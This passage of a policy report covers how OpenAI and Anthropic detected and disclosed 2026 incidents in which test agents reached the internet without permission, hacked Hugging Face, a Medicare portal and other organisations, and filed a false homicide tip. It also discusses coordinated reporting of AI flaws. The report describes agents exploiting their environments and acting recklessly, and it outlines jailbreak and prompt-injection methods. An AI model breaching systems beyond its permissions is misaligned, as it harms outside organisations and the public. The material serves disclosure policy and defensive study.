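The dates in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August reflect much worse on the company than its quick announcement in July. By 26 May, an OpenAI team had seen agents in the research environment exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They shut it down and tightened the access rules. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents were on the public internet again on 8 July, and they began to compromise Hugging Face on 11 July.

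OpenAI had its first warning 46 days before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led it to respond earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI also admitted its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

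On 6 July, a day after finding the damage, OpenAI told a company called JFrog that the agents had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in its software. Software companies have reported vulnerabilities like this for decades, but OpenAI seems to have had no comparable routine for agents that misbehave, so the people who could have stopped the evaluations did not grasp what the agents were doing.

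### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse the agents' behaviour. The two organisations published 91 pages on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37 pages. The security company CrowdStrike separately checked OpenAI's main findings.

OpenAI said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring program worked. This difference matters for designing future tests, because moving the answers somewhere safer would stop agents from copying them but not from looking for what earns a high score. METR also found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages had joined the attack.

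The investigators could not settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period begins after the warnings of May, June and early July, and ends six days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. The public has only OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in June and why they let the evaluation continue, although that account is candid enough to be embarrassing. General Motors also chose and paid its own investigator, Valukas, but he could question more than 230 people about decisions going back over a decade.

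GovAI makes a broader complaint about these voluntary investigations: they identified useful lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions open.

### Eighty-four days at the Medicare portal

The fullest record of any notification comes from Australia, where a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out day by day.

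OpenAI might never have noticed the breach if Hugging Face had not caught a later one. After July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past agent runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded what the agent did to the Medicare portal. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days and knew about it without telling the government for at least 29.

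OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said three other Australian websites might have had contact with the agent, and that his deputy, Richard Marles, later described those visits as entirely normal. If OpenAI had sent warnings on first suspicion, three more agencies might have spent a week looking for intruders. But four weeks is hard to justify given that in July OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents within a day of finding the activity, when it understood far less.

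Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and he also objected to how it did so. OpenAI's security team had emailed a public mailbox where security researchers report possible vulnerabilities. The email described a weakness in the portal, explained what the model had been able to read, and offered a briefing. OpenAI was following the usual software procedure for reporting a flaw in another organisation's product, although its own agent had already exploited this one.

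Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed that reading at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said his colleagues had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that they should have gone to ministers. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported. It would be unfair to assume that Altman had heard about the incident by then, since it was one item in a review of billions of runs.

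The government also caused delays. Services Australia did not open the email for 35 hours and did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not noticed the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

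The public therefore waited 98 days to learn of the breach, and the government knew about it for the last 14. Two weeks is short compared with a typical software embargo, and Services Australia spent part of that time repairing the portal. The delay also shows that the victim of an incident may have its own reasons for keeping quiet. In the week before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published six other cases of misbehaving agents but left this one for him to reveal.

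According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said that OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One quick warning sent under national scrutiny does not establish a habit, but it is a large improvement on the earlier delay of 84 days.

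### Anthropic looked after OpenAI had spoken

After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model had reached systems it was not supposed to, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*. On 30 July it announced that models had compromised three organisations. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In one case a model published malicious software, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).

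There is no sign that any of the three organisations had traced the intrusion to Anthropic, so the company could probably have said nothing. But the first breach had happened in April, and Anthropic checked only because a competitor had been embarrassed.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and whether it was anyone's job to read the network logs. His first letter also raised the British test (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up, his office repeated the question about the logs and unusual activity, which it said Anthropic had not addressed. If nobody was reading the logs, Anthropic needs better monitoring. If someone saw the traffic and let it pass, the case would resemble OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, and a better alarm would not have helped.

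Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July it described a failure of containment, and contrasted this with OpenAI's models, which had broken out of isolation. In September it identified two faults in the models themselves: "biased reasoning", a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. By then it had widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case.

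The Next Web blamed the way companies and their partners set up tests, rather than four separate model failures. Both explanations can be true. A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have fixed the models' recklessness, and customers mostly run these models with an internet connection. Anthropic invited METR to review the cases, initially for eight weeks, and said it would give METR as long as it needed.

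The visa applications and the murder tip surfaced later still, when Anthropic found them in late September, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, which added that the company's report did not give details of every agency involved. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that Anthropic told the White House and said it had notified each agency. Anthropic said the effects had been limited, but warned that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more powerful. The Philadelphia police complained about the delay, though they had found no sign that their systems were breached, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

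On 6 October, at the Australian inquiry where Kwon apologised, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for breaches of Australian government sites and found none. By then Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days, and it told the police there the next day. Nothing suggests that Orr's answer about Australian websites was wrong. The public learned about the American ones three days later.

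### Slow to notice or slow to tell

Hoefer suggests recording separately when an incident happens, when the developer detects it and when the developer notifies someone. Measured this way, most of the delay came before developers knew that anything had happened.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to telling the affected party | Telling the affected party to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
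| Hugging Face | 6 to 8 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic's first breach | 82 to 120 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| First visa forms | About 4 to 5 months | Under 3 weeks | Unknown |
| Murder tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |

If a rule had required developers to tell the affected party within one day of detecting an incident, Services Australia would have heard after at most 56 days instead of 84. The rule would have helped the Philadelphia police much less and made no difference to Hugging Face. To detect incidents sooner, developers have to watch their agents more closely, and both companies say they have begun to do so. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, many of which had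 apparently gone unmonitored until then.

The volume of testing explains much of the slowness. Six cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so a person reading a hundred transcripts a day would find one roughly every eight months. Only automated monitoring can cover that many runs, and the developer has to specify what the monitor should flag. Before July, few people would have thought to search for a model filing a real visa application.

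The mildest incidents took longest to find. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack within about a week because hundreds of agents were disrupting OpenAI's own systems at the same time. The Medicare agent, which read some files and left, took longer to find. It is only limited reassurance that the long delays mostly involved minor incidents, because an agent that copied something valuable and broke nothing would probably have gone unnoticed for just as long.

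The length of a disclosure delay depends on what counts as detection. In the table, OpenAI's delay runs from 19 July, when staff spotted the intrusion that led them to Hugging Face. Counted from 26 May, when a team first saw agents on the internet without permission, OpenAI took 56 days to tell the public. A company will naturally prefer to count from the day it understood an incident, and a victim from the day someone could have understood it. The dispute over the Medicare email is partly about this, because OpenAI spent part of the 29 days confirming what it had already written down.

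### Compared with earlier industries

| Case | What the maker already knew | How long it stayed silent | Who brought it out | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Patients injured at other hospitals | Several months | A hospital physicist and an operator | Six overdoses, three deaths |
| GM ignition switch | Airbag failures, from 2007 | About 7 years | An expert working for a victim's family | 124 deaths accepted by GM's fund |
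| Boeing 737 MAX | A "catastrophic" simulator result, from 2012 | About 6 years | The first crash | 346 deaths |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents on the internet without permission, from 26 May | 56 days from that sign, 2 from detecting the attack | Hugging Face | Internal data, credentials and code exposed |
| OpenAI and Medicare | The same sign, three weeks earlier | At least 29 days | OpenAI's own review | Non-public statistics and file names read |
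| Anthropic's three breaches | Milder forms of the same behaviour | At most 9 days | Anthropic's own review | Malicious software on 15 systems |

AI developers kept quiet for much shorter periods than AECL or General Motors did. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' attack on the same day it learned of it, and told the public the next day. AECL assured a hospital that there had been no other accidents when a patient's lawsuit was already under way. OpenAI and Anthropic also looked for victims who had not complained, whereas General Motors failed to combine its own crash data even as it had more deaths to explain.

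Anthropic says its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the reckless and self-serving reasoning behind the breaches, a claim none of the older manufacturers could make. Customers could in principle have read about the weakness before it hurt anyone. The warning did not help much, because the company and its partner still ran the models in an environment mistakenly connected to the internet.

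OpenAI's prior knowledge looks more like that of the older manufacturers. As at GM, junior staff saw the symptom, classified it as harmless and did not get its meaning across to the people in charge. GM's engineers thought of stalling as an inconvenience. OpenAI's on-call staff thought of the agents' activity as part of a cybersecurity test, which it was, but that did not make it harmless. The timing also resembles events at the hospital in Tyler, where nobody could find a fault after the first Therac-25 overdose and treatment resumed four days before the second. OpenAI found and blocked one fault, but it too resumed its evaluations four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Unlike the older manufacturers, OpenAI published these facts itself, within seven weeks of the breach. The equivalent facts about GM came from a lawyer with 41 million documents, and those about Boeing came from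 a congressional committee.

Unlike a patient or a driver, Hugging Face had a security team and a log of more than 17,000 events, so it could prove what had happened without help from the company responsible. The safety filters of the leading commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-source models instead. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI agent had visited them until its developer contacted them, which puts them in much the same position as the hospitals that relied on AECL.

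No deaths or injuries have been reported from any of these AI incidents, and Marles called the Medicare breach relatively minor. The developers therefore had less to lose by being candid than GM, which faced the recall of 2.6 million cars and a criminal case, or Boeing, which stood to lose its best-selling aircraft. OpenAI's most troublesome model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to sell. Disclosure still disrupted the developers' work. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks. But no AI developer has yet had to admit that a product on which most of its revenue depends has killed people, so the incidents of 2026 don't show how one would behave.

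The cases that become famous are mostly disasters, so the fairest comparison would be with how AECL, GM and Boeing handled small faults that hurt nobody. They may have reported some of those faults promptly.

### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Both also said they would welcome a duty to report. Until that duty exists, the public knows only about the incidents that developers chose to publish and the few that others caught.

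Victims will not detect many such incidents themselves. Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table that clearly recognised an intrusion before a developer or tester explained it, although the maintainer in the British test refused the agent's code. Most of the other cases became known because of Hugging Face. Its announcement exposed OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI then found the Medicare breach during its review. OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search the tests in which it found its own three cases. If Hugging Face had kept worse logs, the public might not have heard about any of these cases in July or September.

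This also makes it risky to compare companies by counting incidents. Suppose ten agents from each of two developers break into something in a year. The first developer searches every transcript, finds eight of the break-ins and publishes them. The second doesn't search, so it has nothing to publish. Newspaper readers would think the second company was safer. The blackmail test had the same effect on a smaller scale, when Anthropic got the headlines for a behaviour that Google's model showed just as often.

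Even the developers that did search have not finished. OpenAI is going back through its agents' tests as far as November 2025, and Anthropic has promised to report further cases as it finds them. The full story of the Citicorp tower took 17 years to come out, while the incidents of 2026 were only a few months old when the companies published these dates. Nobody outside the two companies has yet had the power to demand the rest of the files.

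## Can the disclosure rules for software be applied to a flaw in an AI model?

Anyone with an account can test a developer's model, even without access to the developer's files. Some people who found flaws this way have followed the routine for software flaws, which is to report the flaw privately, wait, and then publish it. This works fairly well when one company runs the model and accepts that the behaviour is a flaw. It helps much less when nobody can repair the flaw, or when copies of the model are already on other people's computers.

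### Training data from ChatGPT

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request made ChatGPT stop answering normally and output text it had memorised during training. For about $200 they collected more than 10,000 such passages, some of which contained real people's contact details. ChatGPT almost never repeated its training data in ordinary use, so earlier tests had made it look safer than it was.

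The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. They also sent drafts to the makers of other models they had tested. Within about a week of publication, journalists found that ChatGPT was refusing such requests. The public got a full account that others could check, and there is no public sign that criminals used the method in the meantime.

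OpenAI blocked one kind of request, but as the researchers pointed out, this left the memorised text inside the model. In January 2024 a security team at Dropbox reported that a variation on the request still worked, and OpenAI blocked that too.

This case was also easy to handle. OpenAI controlled the model, so it could change the product for every user at once. The researchers could prove the leak was real by matching the output to text on the web. Hardly anyone would deny that leaking personal data is a flaw. Few reports about AI models have all these advantages.

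### Reports that do not reproduce

An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same question may get 49 good answers and one terrible one.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 2% of its answers to a certain question. An employee who checks a report of the error by asking the question 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the case. The employee would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error even once. Testing a repair takes just as many attempts, because 150 good answers in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 2%.

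In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that a report about a model's output state how often the bad output appears. The frequency also helps to distinguish a flaw from expected mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Telling its maker that one unwanted email got through is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only require routine retraining. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get any email past the filter.

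Another problem is that companies often change the models they run on their own servers without telling users, as Cattell and colleagues point out. Once the developer has repaired a flaw, nobody outside the company can reproduce it, and the company could truthfully tell the finder that it can't see the problem. The finder's only evidence may be a dated record of the conversation.

### Repairs without a patch

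A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can rewrite it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so when it gives bad advice there is no single line to fix. The developer can put a filter around the model or train it further, though further training may change other behaviour too.

Filters tend to catch attacks their makers have already seen. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that computed strings of apparently meaningless characters. When a user added one to a harmful request, models that would normally refuse often complied. Developers could block the published strings immediately, but anyone could run the program again to generate new ones.

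Prompt injection through planted text has lasted even longer. The security company Preamble says it privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022, and others demonstrated it publicly that September. Four years later, with its safeguards off, the browser agent of Claude Opus 4.8 was still taken over in nearly a third of simulated attacks of this kind. A 90-day embargo makes little sense for a flaw that may persist through several generations of the product.

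A developer that finds a workable filter, however, can protect every customer of a hosted model the same day, whereas software users often put off installing a patch, as the owners of the servers infected by Code Red did.

### One flaw in many companies' models

Zou and colleagues computed their strings on small public models, but the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and occasionally on Claude. Someone who finds a flaw like this has to warn several competing companies. According to Longpre and colleagues, companies that receive a report don't share it with one another by default, so the finder has to fill in a different form for each.

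The list of companies to warn may also be impossible to complete. For example, the person who found the flaw may not know which large developer's model a hotel chain's booking assistant runs on. CERT/CC can arrange a common publication date for a software flaw, but only among makers it can identify. Each additional company warned also makes a leak during the embargo more likely.

### Copies that nobody can recall

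Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public dataset used to train image generators contained links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. The organisation behind the dataset took it offline. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on this material, unless the models had safeguards. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had already made copies and built new models from them.

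Old software can also stay in use long after its maker has repaired it, but the owner of a computer with a security hole normally wants the patch because she is the one at risk. A person who uses a downloaded model to make abusive images has no reason to replace it with a safer version. No repair will reach the people most likely to misuse the old model, though a warning can still help honest users and the developers of later models.

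### Is harmful or biased output a flaw?

The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers problems that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A program that ranks women's job applications below equally good ones from men may harm none of these. Even an attack on a security product can fall outside the catalogue. In 2019, Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious software past Cylance's machine-learning detector. CERT published a note about it, but Cattell and colleagues write that it never received a CVE number.

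Twitter took a broader view in 2021, when it offered prizes for finding bias in the program that cropped users' photographs. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Because Twitter had asked people to look for bias, it could not plausibly deny that bias was a flaw.

A report of bias that the company did not invite can end in stalemate. Cattell and colleagues warn that the report may rest on a biased sample, which outsiders cannot easily detect. The company may also reject a sound report by claiming that the errors are within the normal range, which outsiders cannot check.

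Developers can disagree about simpler matters too. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, and doesn't try to stop users from extracting it. A company that keeps its system prompt secret would probably call such extraction a leak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a finder, a developer and a government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and the product was unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but Fable has stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around these safeguards.

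Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. But a source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was also among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*).

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the department's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Reuters saw a copy of the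 letter and reported that it mentioned a risk. Both accounts can be right, since a letter can mention a risk without describing the method that creates it.

Anthropic said the same evening that it had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order. It still had to guess whether this was the right report and why officials considered the flaw so serious.

At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, reviewed Amazon's report. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to "fix this code". Moussouris thought defenders do this every day, and told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response was disproportionate. Anthropic's officials told the administration that the jailbreak did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable's safety systems.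 Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop.

Administration officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). They may also have had information that Anthropic lacked. An earlier Fortune article (2026) cited a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak. Such a suspicion would have justified acting quickly, but it would also have been a strong reason to send Anthropic the details.

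Some people suspected other motives. A source told Axios that Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" in handling the release had annoyed officials, and The Decoder reported that the order came only after the company ignored a request to withdraw the model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

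The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had a great deal at stake in the dispute, though Moussouris had reached a similar view.

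*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the two weeks a joint effort to "analyze and approve" Fable. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

OpenAI had 90 days to deal with a flaw that exposed personal data, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout. Anthropic had to withdraw two products on the day it received the order. Governments have sometimes acted quickly on ordinary software too. In January 2024 CISA gave US federal agencies about two days to disconnect remote-access products made by Ivanti. But CISA knew that attackers were exploiting flaws in those products, and its order applied only to the agencies' own systems.

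Software companies also have a common scale for the severity of a vulnerability, but AI companies had none for jailbreaks. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily they can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can learn the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

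If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score 0 on the scale Anthropic published after the dispute. That score would favor Anthropic, but anyone with the report could check the company's claim by trying the same requests on other models.

The scale measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it scores 0 today because every scanner can find Log4Shell. The score of an unrepaired jailbreak could therefore fall only because the developer's competitors had caught up.

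Secrecy can also lower the score, because a technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets no points for ease of discovery, while a public one gets the maximum. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its score, which developers could use as an argument against publication. The draft partly allows for flaws that have no quick fix, because assessors can raise their level.

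### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. The developer first expands its model card to state the model's purpose, scope and limits. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that stated purpose and scope. An automated process helps to reproduce reported behaviour, and an independent panel settles disputes.

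A developer could avoid most complaints under this definition by describing its model narrowly. The proposal therefore allows the scope to grow when people commonly use a model for something its maker did not foresee. If a company sold a program for summarising legal documents and thousands of patients used it to interpret their medical results, serious errors in its interpretations could become reportable flaws.

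*To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a similar process at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. In the trial, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a public language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned money if they showed that its documentation needed to change. Staff from OLMo's safety programme judged the entries, so the trial did not test the independent panel. Companies would probably resist the panel more than any other part of the process, because it would let outsiders overrule them on what counts as a flaw in their own product.

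*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), written by a broader group of 34 authors, recommends three measures. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who look for them in good faith. A coordination body would send each report to everyone affected.

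Longpre and Appel's summary describes this body as a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass a report to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay and handle requests for more time. Someone who found a jailbreak that affects five companies would not have to negotiate with each of them. But the center would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would store unrepaired flaws in one place.

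FLARE-AI, a reporting form that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is an attempt to build part of this system. They first surveyed 12 existing systems, of which only three let the reporter stay anonymous and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from 7 on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the form run by MITRE, a non-profit that also manages the CVE catalogue. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that developers had reporting channels.

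Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some testers tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI first asks a few questions to classify the problem, then shows only the relevant ones. It requires six answers, and the full form has 17 to 30 questions. Users can download the finished report or have it sent to several developers and databases at once.

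This should save time and mean fewer flaws are reported to only one of the affected companies. But a form cannot make a company reply, and companies may still disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw.

### Rewards and legal protection for outside researchers

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI started one in April 2023 and raised its top reward to $100,000 in 2025, but the programme covers conventional security problems and excludes most harmful answers from OpenAI's models. Google divides attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts three of them in its reward programme, according to Longpre and colleagues. Google sends reports of harmful content to other channels.

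Developers have also paid for the jailbreaks they fear most. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break an experimental filter meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened another channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

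These programmes leave out many flaws that fall between stolen passwords and weapons of mass destruction. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders may find no programme that pays for the report. Some bounties also restrict what a finder may say. OpenAI's programme for biological risks required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for a working jailbreak, but the agreement also stops the finder from publishing if the company does nothing.

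Looking for flaws can also be legally risky. Longpre and Appel point out that companies' terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which careful testing often requires. A company can also close a tester's account without suing. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney more than once while showing that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

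In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy may not protect someone who tests a model for bias, since bias isn't usually a security problem. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into AI bias and other harmful output from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' own terms rather than from the ban.

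More than 300 people had signed an open letter earlier that year asking AI companies to promise safe harbour to independent testers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour promise for AI research. It protects only people who test the products of companies that adopt it, and no company can promise that a prosecutor or another firm will not take legal action.

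Sexual images of children are illegal, so a tester who gets a model to produce one may have committed a crime whatever her purpose, and sending it to the developer as evidence could be another. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only one gave any guidance on this. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce such images.

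### Does publishing an unfixable flaw mainly help attackers?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe raised the most serious objection to copying the software rules. They were writing about AI research in general, soon after the argument over GPT-2, but their reasoning also applies to flaws in models.

Publication helps both people who want to misuse knowledge and people who want to prevent misuse. It helps attackers more if they would not have learned the same thing otherwise and have the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if a good countermeasure exists and can spread easily to everyone who needs it.

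Software does well on both of the defenders' conditions, because a company can write a patch once and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI research exposes weaknesses in people and institutions instead of software. For example, a program that imitates voices exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which no software update can fix. They concluded that the field couldn't assume publication helps defenders more than attackers just because it usually does in software, but they did not conclude that AI researchers should keep their work secret.

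The timing rules for software disclosure also assume that the flaw will eventually be fixed. If it won't be, an embargo has no natural end, and the finder has to decide whether the public should ever learn the details.

One reply is that attackers often know about a flaw before it is disclosed. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make a master key for a building from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Building owners could not cheaply replace every lock, and locksmiths complained that he had helped burglars, though some locksmiths had known the trick for years. Jailbreaks are probably even harder to keep secret, because thousands of people look for them and many post what they find on social media.

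Users who know about a flaw can also protect themselves without a repair. A company that knows about prompt injection can decide not to let its email assistant make payments. An early warning is especially useful for a flaw that will last, since it reaches people before they build their business around the product.

Neither reply works well for a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon. The likely victims aren't customers of the AI company, so they can't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. Attackers may need little skill, since many jailbreaks are text that anyone can copy. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection is convincing here, at least against publishing the exact method before the developer has blocked it.

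It also applies much more to published weights than to hosted models. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for all its users at once, but a developer can't do this for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak in such a model would have good reason to tell the developer and the government, warn the public in general terms, and never publish the text of the jailbreak.

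### Telling the public less than the developers

Tiered disclosure means telling the public that a flaw exists and what it could do, while giving the details only to people who can act on them. Anthropic did something like this with a jailbreak that fills a very long prompt with invented examples of a model obeying harmful requests. The company described the technique to researchers at competing companies before publishing it in April 2024. It also reported that one countermeasure had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

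For a dangerous jailbreak that works on several hosted models, the tiers might look like this:

| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the affected models | The full method and how often it works | Immediately |
| Government testers | The method, and later the new safeguard to test | Within days |
| Businesses that use the models | Which products are affected and what to switch off | As soon as they can act on it |
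| The public | That the flaw exists, what harm it could do and who is working on it | At the same time as the businesses |
| Other researchers | Enough detail to check the claim | After a repair, or under supervision if there is none |

Anthropic has already promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards. A government that receives such reports could use the jailbreaks itself or respond with another sudden ban, so developers will want to know in advance what officials may do with the information.

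A restricted tier is difficult to organise, as biologists discovered in 2011. Two research teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods and give them only to people who needed them. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified or for getting the details to them. After months of argument the board changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

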